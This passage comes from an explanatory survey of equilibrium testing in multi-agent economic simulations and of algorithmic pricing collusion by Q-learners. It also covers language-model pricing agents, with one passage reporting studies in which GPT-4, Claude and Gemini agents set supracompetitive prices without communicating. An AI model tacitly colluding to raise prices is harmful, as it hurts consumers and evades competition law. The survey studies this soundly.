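The equilibrium may not hold in the full game, because a policy missing from the list could do better. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a fraction of 0.4, which earns about 50.5 against two rivals who use 0.3, so adding it to the list doesn't change the equilibrium. A bidder who uses 0.2 or plans ahead for the later auctions might still gain. The equilibrium also depends on the number of bidders. When five bidders all use 0.3, each earns 37.6, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2.

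The payoffs in the table are estimates, which adds another source of error. If each estimate is within 2 of its true value, a measured gain of 3 could be anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 7. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves bounds on how much such errors can add to regret, but the bounds cover only the strategies in the table.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

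Someone still has to choose the policies on the list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which uses reinforcement learning to find them:

1. Start with one policy for each agent, such as acting at random.
2. For each agent, train a best response to the other agents' current mixtures of policies.
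3. Add the new policies to the agents' lists.
4. Simulate the new combinations and add their payoffs to the table.
5. Solve the enlarged game to get new mixtures, and return to step 2.

A mixture gives each policy on the list a probability. Before each simulation, an agent draws one policy from its mixture and keeps it throughout. One agent learns at a time while its opponents' mixtures stay fixed, which avoids the non-stationarity of independent learning.

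Suppose the two wheat growers each start with a single policy, producing 25 tonnes. The best response to that is 18.75 tonnes, so both add it to their lists. In the enlarged game, 18.75 is the better choice whatever the other grower does, so both switch to it. The best response to 18.75 is about 20.31, and the best response to that is about 19.92. After three rounds, the growers are within 0.1 tonnes of the Nash equilibrium.

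Mixtures matter more in matching pennies. If both players start with only heads, the player who wants the coins to differ adds tails. The other player then adds tails too, and in the solution of the enlarged game both show heads half the time, which is the equilibrium that gradient ascent circled without reaching.

PSRO also tests for deviations as it runs, since a new policy that earns more than the current mixture is a profitable deviation. But if training misses a profitable deviation, PSRO may stop too soon, so the lower-bound problem remains. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to list every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in games with more than two players, or in which one side's gain is not the other's loss, its policies can overfit to one equilibrium.

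### One economy solved in two ways

Dwarakanath and colleagues compared PSRO with independent learning in their small national economy, which has two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. Each simulation lasts 40 quarters. One firm is a technology company, and the other is a farm that needs more labour. The first household is twice as productive as the second at the technology firm, but the two households are equally productive at the farm.

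Firms maximise profit, minus a penalty for unsold stock. The central bank gets a higher reward when inflation is close to 2% and production is high. The government maximises the households' welfare and gives more weight to households with little savings. The two households share one neural network and the two firms share another, so PSRO treated the economy as a game between four players.

To measure regret, the researchers let one agent type at a time switch to the policy that the other training method produced. They averaged each type's discounted reward over 100 simulations. The percentages show regret relative to the reward without switching.

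| Agent type | Regret under independent learning | Regret under PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.00 (0.00%) | 0.00 (0.00%) |
| Firms | 3.82 (5.33%) | 0.00 (0.00%) |
| Central bank | 0.00 (0.00%) | 0.17 (1.27%) |
| Government | 0.39 (0.06%) | 0.00 (0.00%) |
| Total | 4.21 (0.22%) | 0.17 (0.01%) |

The 5.33% is good evidence that independent learning had not reached an equilibrium, because it is a lower bound and is well above zero. The zeros are much weaker evidence that an agent had nothing to gain by deviating. Each entry tests only one alternative policy, so the households' zero under independent learning means only that the PSRO households' policy would have been no better for them. The paper does not report training a new deviation against either final profile. It also gives no margins of error, so the central bank's 0.17 could be noise.

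The totals are hard to interpret because they add rewards in different units. Dwarakanath and colleagues acknowledge this and so report percentages, but the total percentage has the same problem. The table's figures imply a reward of about 72 for the firms, out of roughly 1,900 for all four types. Even if the firms could have raised their reward by half, the total regret would have been below 2%. Averages can be just as misleading. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the average gain from deviating across n players, and notes that one player's gain can be up to n times the average.

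Although total regret was low under both methods, they produced different economies:

- **Work:** Only under PSRO did the less skilled household work longer than the other, and it also consumed more.
- **Wages and prices:** The farm paid slightly more than the technology firm under independent learning, but both paid the same low wages under PSRO. The farm charged less under both methods, by a smaller margin under PSRO.
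- **Taxes:** The government set lower tax rates under PSRO but collected about as much, because households worked more.
- **Inflation:** Both methods met the 2% target on average, but independent learning also produced some quarters with very high inflation.

An adviser asking what tax rate would raise a given amount of revenue would therefore get a different answer from each method. This may be because the economy has several equilibria, or because agents can be some way from an equilibrium and still lose little. If both wheat growers produce 22 tonnes, each earns 748 dollars and could earn 760.50 by alone cutting output to 19.5 tonnes, so regret is only 1.7%. But the price is 56 dollars, which is 40% of the way from the Nash price to the competitive price. A researcher who accepted any regret below 2% would badly underestimate the growers' market power.

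### A hundred consumers, ten firms and a government

In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a much larger economy. It has 100 consumers, who decide where to work, for how long, and what to buy. Ten firms set wages and prices, and a government taxes wages and profits and shares the revenue equally among consumers. Prices do not have to clear the markets, so the simulator rations any good that runs short. In the "open" version of the economy, firms can also export a limited quantity to buyers who do not respond to the price.

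When all the agents learned at once, the economy often shut down. Firms that try random prices often make their goods unaffordable, and a government that tries random tax rates can take most of what people earn. Consumers may then learn that work is pointless before the firms and the government have learned to set better prices and tax rates.

Curry and colleagues therefore trained the agents in stages. Consumers learned first, with fixed wages and prices and a penalty for working that started low and gradually increased. The firms then varied their wages and prices at random over a widening range, so that consumers could learn to respond before the firms started learning. The researchers introduced taxes in the same way, and the government learned last. This usually kept the economy running, but the researchers acknowledge that it may favour some solutions over others.

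To test a result, Curry and colleagues froze two of the three agent types and continued to train the third. Over ten random seeds, the gain from this extra training was always below 3% for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government, and usually much smaller. They state that these figures are lower bounds on the possible gain.

Each percentage is the gain divided by the reward's improvement during training. If the firms' reward rose from 20 to 120 during training and then to 129 in the test, the reported gain would be 9%. Changing the reward's units or adding a constant to it would not affect this figure, which is an advantage over the percentages in the table above. But the figure also depends on the reward at the start of training. If the firms' reward had started at −880, the same gain of 9 would be only 0.9%.

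### Deviations by one firm or by all of them

In a Nash equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its policy alone, but Curry and colleagues retrained all ten firms together, and Dwarakanath and colleagues switched both firms at once. Testing joint changes and testing one firm at a time can give opposite results. In the wheat market, each grower earns 800 dollars in the Nash equilibrium but would earn 833 if both cut back to about 16.7 tonnes, so a joint test would show a profitable deviation from the equilibrium. If the growers already form a cartel and produce 16.7 tonnes each, a joint test would show no profitable deviation, although either grower could earn 868 by expanding alone to 20.8 tonnes.

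Curry and colleagues describe their results as equilibria between agent types, and warn that the best policy for a whole type may not be best for each of its members. In some of their tests, the consumers' reward fell when the consumers were retrained, which they suggest happened because consumers were competing for a limited supply of goods. The drop also shows that retraining can fail to find the best policy for consumers as a group, since that policy cannot be worse for the group than the one they already had.

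The opposite problem is that a test of single agents misses gains from acting together. The wheat growers have zero regret in the Nash equilibrium, but both would prefer a cartel. If real firms can coordinate, or workers can form a union, zero regret does not show that an outcome will last. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, since ten firms can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and a hundred households about 10³⁰.

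### What the 15% welfare gain compares

*Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2023), a short conference version of this work, reports that learned taxes achieve 15% higher social welfare than baseline taxes. In the longer paper, the baselines are fixed tax rates between 20% and 80%, and welfare is a weighted sum of the consumers' and firms' rewards. The best fixed rates achieved a welfare of 3,160, while learned taxes achieved between 3,000 and 4,000, depending on which solution the agents reached. The gain of almost 15% is for the best learned solution.

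Welfare in the worst solution was about 5% lower than with the best fixed tax, so this result does not show that a government should expect a 15% gain from a learned tax. Welfare differs by about 1,000 between solutions, more than twice the roughly 470 that a 15% gain would add to the best fixed tax's 3,160. The top of the stated range would be a 27% gain, so the range and the 15% figure may come from different sets of runs. A fairer comparison would run both kinds of tax from many random seeds and compare their averages, because some of the apparent gain may come from picking the luckiest run.

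The solutions also differed in wages, prices and working hours. In the open economy, some firms charged high prices and relied on exports, while others charged less and sold to consumers too. In the closed economy, most runs ended with very low wages and little work or production, but one reached much higher welfare. The researchers found only small gains from deviating from these solutions, so the test did not help them choose between the two outcomes.

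### The cost of testing more agents

PSRO's payoff table grows quickly, because n agents with K policies each have Kⁿ combinations. In Dwarakanath and colleagues' experiment, each of the four agent types started with one policy and added one in each of eight rounds, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. At ten simulations per combination, filling the table took about 66,000 simulations, compared with 3,200 for training the policies. PSRO took about seven hours, and independent learning took less than one. If each of the two households and two firms had its own list of policies, there would have been 9⁶ = 531,441 combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove this simulation step.

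The check takes less computation when agents are interchangeable, because only the number of agents using each policy matters. A hundred identical households with five policies have about 4.6 million distinct combinations, far fewer than 5¹⁰⁰ but still too many to simulate. Wellman and colleagues describe an approximation called deviation-preserving reduction. To find one household's payoff, researchers let it choose its own policy and divide the other 99 into three blocks of 33, each using a single policy. The reduced game has four players and 70 distinct combinations, and one household can still deviate alone. In one study of financial markets with up to 216 agents, this method added little regret, although the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

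Checking a single profile takes much less computation than solving the game. If all 100 households use the same policy and there are four others on the list, only four deviations need testing.

A payoff table also leaves out the order of moves. Suppose a firm keeps rivals out by threatening a price war that it would not want to fight. If no rival ever enters, the firm never has to fight the price war, so the threat does not affect its regret. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) represents the simulated game as a tree of successive moves, which lets researchers apply stricter equilibrium concepts that can rule out such threats.

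### Stronger tests

To certify a profile as an approximate equilibrium, researchers need an upper bound on regret. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) derives one by testing a grid of possible bids against simulated rivals and calculating how much more a bid between the grid points could earn. A small change in a bid usually has little effect on the payoff, but the payoff can jump if the change affects who wins, so the calculation depends on how often such jumps can occur between neighbouring bids. Once the bound allows for sampling error, it holds with high probability.

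Upper bounds on the gain from deviating can be very tight. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018), the upper and lower bounds, averaged over eight auction settings, were practically identical once the method checked 8,192 points. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) derives an upper bound for Markov games with finitely many states and actions. The method adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the simulation has rarely tried, so the bound is unlikely to underestimate the value of the best deviation.

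These methods are hard to apply to whole economies. A household in Dwarakanath and colleagues' simulator observes eight numbers, including its savings and the firms' wages and prices. Dividing each into ten levels gives 100 million possible observations, with 625 possible actions for each. Even this count leaves out the household's past observations, which could help it predict what the other agents will do.

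For larger simulations, researchers can at least search for profitable deviations with several methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses two reinforcement learning algorithms and a policy that looks one step ahead, and keeps the best result. This makes it less likely that a weakness in one algorithm will hide a profitable deviation, but as the paper states, the result is still a lower bound on the most an agent could gain by deviating.

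Researchers could also measure how good their search is by testing it on a smaller problem with a known answer. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates the most that any player could win against particular opponents in two small versions of poker, and reports what fraction of this its own agent wins. In an economy, the comparison should start from what the agent already earns. In the example of the firm that earned 100, the search found a policy that earned 103, while the best possible policy earned 117. The search reached 88% of the best possible reward but only 18% of the available gain (3 out of 17). A search that finds most of the gain in a small economy may still miss much more in a large one, where there are many more policies to try.

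## Simulated pricing algorithms and the dispute over learned collusion

Researchers have examined learned policies more closely in simulated pricing than in any other economic setting, partly because the results matter for competition law. Most countries prohibit sellers from agreeing to keep prices high, but if their pricing programs learn to keep them high without communicating, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

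Economists say that firms collude when each keeps its price high because the others would retaliate if it didn't. Firms can also charge high prices without colluding if none of them has discovered that a lower price would earn more, but those prices might not last once one firm buys better software. It therefore matters whether learning programs that charge high prices have also learned to punish a rival that undercuts them, and whether their policies form an equilibrium.

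### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated the market that many later studies have copied. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each period they choose their prices at the same time. Each buyer picks one of the two products or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of the buyers is

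q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 )

Economists call this logit demand. The firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. In the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, each firm charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Any price above the one-shot Nash price is called supracompetitive.

Each firm uses a Q-learning program that chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The program observes both firms' prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and its table has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. In the main experiment, the chance of choosing a random price starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

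Over 1,000 sessions, the two firms earned on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make above the Nash equilibrium level. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out why the firms didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues froze the policies and forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

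A short price war is enough to make a single undercut unprofitable. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 0.355 in that period, a gain of 0.032. If both firms then charge the Nash price for one period, that firm earns 0.100 less than it would have at 1.78, a loss about three times its gain.

Two other results support the view that retaliation keeps prices high. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, also priced almost competitively.

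### Explanations that need no punishment

Other researchers have proposed ways that prices could stay high without punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) review several of them in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*.

Abada and Lambin argue that the programs explore too little to discover what undercutting would earn. But in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, so more exploration of the same kind does not remove the high prices. The timing of exploration may matter more than the amount. Most random trials happen early, when the rival is also choosing at random, so they reveal little about how it will respond once it has settled. A program might also have to undercut twice in a row to discover that undercutting is profitable. When it explores 2% of the time, it randomly picks any given pair of successive prices only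 about once in 560,000 periods.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes focus on how programs update their estimates. A Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it charged, so its estimates for other prices can become badly out of date. Suppose a short-sighted firm last charged 1.60 when its rival was at 1.47, and earned 0.208. Both firms now charge 1.78 and each earn 0.323. The firm's table still lists 0.208 for 1.60, so that price looks worse than 1.78, although it would now earn 0.355.

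In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's test, the program also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updated its estimates for all those prices. For short-sighted programs, this brought prices down to the competitive level. The result shows that high prices can come from missing information, but a real firm can make this calculation only if it has a reasonable model of demand.

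Banchio and Mantegazza found that two programs' errors can become correlated in a way that keeps prices high. Suppose each program has no memory and can charge a high or a low price. When both charge the low price, both earn little and lower their estimates of that price's profit. They may then switch to the high price at about the same time, and each attributes the resulting profit to its own price, although it depended on both prices. If one later returns to the low price, it profits for a while, but the other soon follows and both programs' estimates for the low price fall again.

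These programs cannot punish each other because they keep no record of each other's past actions. The result seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that programs without memory priced almost competitively. The difference may arise because Banchio and Mantegazza's programs kept exploring at a constant rate, while Calvano and colleagues' gradually stopped. The correlation also depends on how quickly the programs learn.

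In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) tested the punishment explanation by raising one firm's price instead of cutting it. A price rise helps the rival, which has no obvious reason to punish it, but a price war followed anyway. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished deviations from them. Epivent and Lambin note that this behaviour can still occur in an equilibrium.

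Eschenbaum and colleagues suspected that the programs had overfitted to their training partners. To test this, they froze the policies and paired programs from separate training runs that differed only in their random seed. On average, prices fell back to the Nash level. But when each program could observe only its own last price, prices stayed high with the new partners.

Pricing programs that ignore their rival can still keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes one way this can happen, called self-punishment. After undercutting its rival, a program responds to its own low price by keeping its price low for a while, which reduces its profit. A regulator who only checked whether programs react to competitors' prices would miss this.

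### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published an audit that applied many of these tests to the same programs. They rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods each, and froze the policies.

Their collusion index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.67, which is consistent with the 85% profit gain in the original study because profit changes little near the monopoly price. A price of 1.78, for example, is 68% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but profit at that price is 87% of the way from Nash profit to monopoly profit.

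The apparent punishment also recurred. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. But when they raised one firm's price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average.

In 914 pairs, prices ended up the same from all 225 possible starting states. These pairs would therefore have returned to their old prices after any disturbance, whether or not the programs were punishing anything. Some of this is automatic, because two frozen policies with only 225 states must eventually repeat themselves. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their old prices 70% of the time, in about 14 periods. The trained pairs did so 99% of the time, in about 5.

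Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 92% of their sessions and took it as evidence that the programs had learned to resume cooperation. They also noted that after a small undercut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that this made sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that drifted back to its resting point. This argument is weaker than it looks because a Q-table treats prices as unordered labels, so even a mechanical return can pass through prices far from where it started.

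The price cuts may have another source. Against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random, the most profitable price works out to about 1.58. A program that learned most of its responses to unusual states early in training, when its rival was choosing at random, would tend to charge about that much in those states. A fall from 1.78 to 1.58 would account for most of the drop that Calvano and colleagues observed.

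A rule that responds to every disturbance can still deter undercutting. In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners followed win-stay lose-shift. With two prices, a firm following this rule charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. After any mismatch, both firms charge the low price once and then return to the high one, so prices recover from every state. If the prices are 1.78 and 1.47, a firm that undercuts gains about 0.01 and then loses about 0.10. With a discount factor of 0.95, these policies form an equilibrium in which punishment deters undercutting. The audit's findings about price rises and universal recovery therefore do not rule out punishment.

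### Strangers and better deviations

The audit also paired frozen programs with partners from other training runs. The collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell just as far when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

The researchers averaged over all 225 starting states. Two programs that had each settled on a constant 1.78 would both keep charging it if they started there, but from most states, programs that had not trained together could not return to a shared high price. Each had learned only half of a recovery path that worked with the partner it trained with. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, when Calvano and colleagues rematched programs that could still learn, their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Changing partners therefore disrupts high prices, but may not do so permanently.

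The researchers also paired each program with an opponent that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut this opponent and triggered the permanent punishment. This shows that most programs had not learned, in general, that undercutting can bring retaliation. It is weaker evidence about how they responded to their training partners, since the new opponent behaved in ways they had rarely encountered.

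The strongest evidence in the audit comes from calculating exact best responses. A computer can do this once the rival's policy is frozen, because there are only 225 states. Switching to the best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 94% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents did so in only one pair.

A single undercut can lose money even if a longer one would be profitable. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60, and its rival responds by charging 1.72 for as long as the firm stays at 1.60. The firm could then earn 0.330 every period instead of 0.323. But its own learned policy might respond to the cut by lowering the price to 1.47 and starting a price war. The standard test returns the firm to that policy after one period, so it records a loss. The best-response calculation would show that the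 firm should stay at 1.60.

The average gain of 17.5% is also larger than the gain of about 10% a firm could make by undercutting a typical rival that kept its price at 1.78 regardless. In many pairs, the best policy probably also steers the rival towards higher prices and then undercuts those prices. This is hard to reconcile with the rival having learned an effective punishment.

### How half the sessions could be equilibria

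Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both firms played a best response in the states they reached. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. The audit found one such pair of firms in 1,024.

Longer training explains part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, and the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gain did not disappear.

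The two studies also seem to have tested different deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original method as checking whether a firm could gain by changing one action and then returning to its learned policy. The original description is ambiguous. It refers to best responses, but it also describes solving a system of linear equations, which is what one would do if the firm's later behaviour were fixed.

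If that reading is right, the results are compatible. A deviating firm can enter states it would never normally reach and make a small gain in each of them. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain worth 0.5% of total discounted profit in every period adds up to 10%, because the discounted periods sum to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the average loss across all states, including those the firms never reached, was 1.8%, so such gains could have accumulated. If the original study did calculate full best responses, the disagreement needs another explanation.

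Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to stop pricing programs from punishing rivals that undercut them. They reduced a program's reward whenever its prices depended on whether its rival had recently undercut it. This only partly lowered the profit gain. They also gave programs artificial experiences in which undercutting went unpunished, but this alone had little effect. Together, the two changes reduced the profit gain from 88% to nearly zero.

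Sivachandran and Paleja's results do not clearly support their assumption that punishment sustains the high prices. If punishment were the whole explanation, penalising it should have been enough to lower prices. The artificial experiences also supply the information that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes thought was missing, so the combined result is consistent with both explanations.

### A learner that treats prices as numbers

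A Q-table cannot represent that a price of 1.60 is close to one of 1.61. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a newer method in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the programs can charge any price within a range. They learn where to explore instead of following a fixed schedule.

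In the same two-firm market, some pairs of algorithms reached high prices with apparent punishments for undercutting within 50,000 periods, while Q-learning took about a million. How long this would take in a real market depends on how often prices change. After 50,000 periods, undercutting for one period was not profitable in 36% of the tests.

Frick describes these cases as mutual best responses, but Frick's two tests are weaker than the audit's because neither searches for the best possible policy. The first forces one firm to undercut once and then returns it to its learned policy. 92% of the audited Q-learning pairs passed this same test. The second repeats the undercut for five periods, and 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable remained so.

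The 36% is also hard to interpret as a measure of collusion. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of undercuts were unprofitable. Undercutting near the Nash price is unprofitable even without punishment, so passing the test at that stage is not evidence of it. Profitable undercuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so many pairs that failed the test were close to passing it.

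The profit gain averaged only about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60% across runs. Frick calculates that firms choosing prices at random from the same range would gain about 40%, so high profits can arise without coordination.

Individual policies provide better evidence of punishment. In one run that Frick examined closely, the firms gradually returned to high prices after a small price cut, but after a large cut both settled at a second resting point near the Nash price. In most of the audited Q-learning pairs, the long-run price did not depend on the deviation in this way. An exact or near-exact best-response calculation for this pair would show whether the threat of permanently low prices was enough to deter every deviation.

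Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another common neural-network method. It reached high prices faster than the other methods in Frick's experiments, with profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Its policy was the furthest from an equilibrium because a rival could easily have undercut it.

### High prices from a wrong model of demand

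Many firms set prices with a simpler method than reinforcement learning. They estimate how their sales depend on their price, then choose the price that maximises estimated profit. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this method can produce monopoly prices if firms leave their competitors' prices out of the estimate.

Suppose a firm sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's, and production costs nothing. Both firms charge 4 in the Nash equilibrium, and a monopolist would charge 6. If the rival stays at 4, the firm's sales are 16 − 2p₁ and it correctly chooses 4. But if the two prices always move together, the firm observes sales of 12 − p₁. Customers seem less sensitive to its price than they are, so the firm chooses 6.

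Prices can start moving together without communication. Suppose two firms begin by experimenting independently with prices around 3. Each estimates that it sells about 15 − 2p units at price p, and raises its price to 3.75. Each then has data from when both prices were near 3 and from when both were near 3.75. Each firm's sales fell by only 0.75 units between the two periods because its rival raised its price too. Both firms conclude that customers are not very sensitive to price and raise their prices again.

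Baek and colleagues prove where prices end up if firms start with the same average price, experiment very little and continue for long enough. Prices that start below the Nash price or above the monopoly price reach the monopoly level, while prices that start between the two settle where they started. The firms' starting prices need not match exactly, but they must be fairly similar. They also found supracompetitive prices in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market.

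Firms in this model cannot punish their rivals because they do not observe their rivals' prices. The outcome is also fragile. Baek and colleagues cite two studies in which prices converged to the Nash equilibrium when firms kept varying them independently, unless something else linked the firms' decisions. A firm that occasionally randomised its prices could measure how its customers actually respond and would discover that it was charging too much.

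### Choosing an algorithm is also a strategic decision

Most simulations give every firm the same algorithm with the same settings. Real firms choose their own software and can change settings that lead to low profits.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treated this choice as a game between two designers. Each designer chose a Q-learner's step size, exploration rate and discount factor from ten values of each, giving 1,000 possible programs. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairings for 40,000 rounds each, in a market where the cheaper seller served all the buyers. Each designer's payoff was their program's average profit over the rounds.

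The game between designers had a single Nash equilibrium, in which both chose a step size of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.28, so the programs kept trying random prices more than a quarter of the time. The resulting prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Joint profits were highest when the designers chose very different settings, but then at least one of them would have wanted to change their own.

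Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and argue that regulators should look for this coordination. Their evidence is limited to one set of modelling choices. All the programs explored at a constant rate, so the simulations did not directly test the gradually decreasing exploration that Calvano and colleagues used. Designers also counted profits earned during learning, so a firm that trained its program in advance, or expected to use it for many years, might choose different settings. If one vendor supplied both firms, it would choose both sets of settings and could favour high joint profits.

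### Markets run by language models

Language models can also set prices, without hundreds of thousands of periods of training in the market. Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and told them to maximise long-run profit, and the agents soon charged supracompetitive prices. Small changes in the wording of the instruction affected how high prices went.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested four-firm markets using the cheapest model from each of four providers. In each of 200 periods, a model received the last 20 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits and short notes it had written to itself. It was given its costs but not the demand formula, and could not communicate with the other firms. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows average results over 20 runs in which all four firms used the same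 model.

| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

The GPT result shows that a low profit gain does not necessarily mean competition, because prices often drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. Gemini firms always started at 3.00 and in four runs stayed there, although each earned less than half its Nash profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the firms could all have earned more by cutting prices together.

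Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms had a profit gain of 92%, higher than either model achieved alone, while markets with one firm from each provider had a profit gain of only 2%. The evidence for individual combinations is weak, because most of the differences could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Lee tested only one prompt, and the ranking of models will probably change as providers update them.

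The firms' behaviour in these markets does not look much like deterrence. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude firms that were newly undercut lowered their own prices in the next period only about a fifth of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini firms mostly tolerated being undercut. Lee does not calculate best responses, but if the other three firms stayed at the monopoly price, a firm that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Unless large cuts provoke a much stronger response than small ones, these high prices are unlikely to be an equilibrium.

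### Trading programs and two routes to high profits

Punishment and learning errors may each explain high profits under different market conditions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated Q-learning traders who have private information about an asset's value. Large orders reveal this information and move the price, so each trader can profit more by trading cautiously, but only if the others do the same. When there was little random trading in the market, the traders learned to trade cautiously and to respond to suspicious price movements with a period of aggressive trading. When random trading made it hard to tell what had moved the price, this punishment no longer worked, but profits could still stay high because of a bias in learning. A trader that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck often stopped making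 such trades, so it never learned that they were profitable on average.

### Which claims survive

Independent teams have reproduced the high prices many times, but how high they are depends heavily on the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices without changing the price range or the amount of training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Firms that can set prices to the cent are closer to the 200-price case, although they might also train their programs for longer. Calvano and colleagues' 85% is therefore a poor forecast of what pricing software would do in a particular market.

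The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that Q-learners punish undercutting. Their price cuts make a single, brief undercut unprofitable but do not deter the best deviation. Neither side has fully explained the evidence. If the price cuts are leftovers from early training, it is unclear why high prices nearly disappeared when Calvano and colleagues made the programs short-sighted or removed their memory. But lowering the discount factor also changes how quickly a Q-learner replaces old information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat of retaliation. The audit used a discount factor of 0.95 throughout. Repeating its best-response calculations at lower values would help show whether the incentive to undercut changes with prices.

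The weakest claim is that the learned policies are an equilibrium. A firm that knew its rival's fixed policy could usually earn much more by changing its own, so an economist should not use the equilibrium theory of collusion to predict how these programs would respond to a merger or a new competitor. The high prices might still last for some time, because a real firm does not know its rival's policy, and a rival that was still learning might adapt before the firm could exploit it.

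## Simulations used to design taxes and other government policies

When a government changes a tax, people change how much they work, buy and save, so the government has to predict their response to choose a good rate. In two-level learning, researchers train a simulated government, usually called the planner, to set taxes or other rules while simulated households or firms learn how to respond. This lets researchers try reforms that no country could safely test. However, rules that the planner learns in the simulator may not work in a real economy.

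### A leader and its followers

Economists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game. A leader moves first, the followers see its move and respond, and a good leader takes their response into account.

Suppose the government in the wheat town wants to raise as much money as possible from a tax of t dollars per tonne. If the growers take the price as given, they sell 50 − t/2 tonnes in total, so the tax raises

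t × (50 − t/2)

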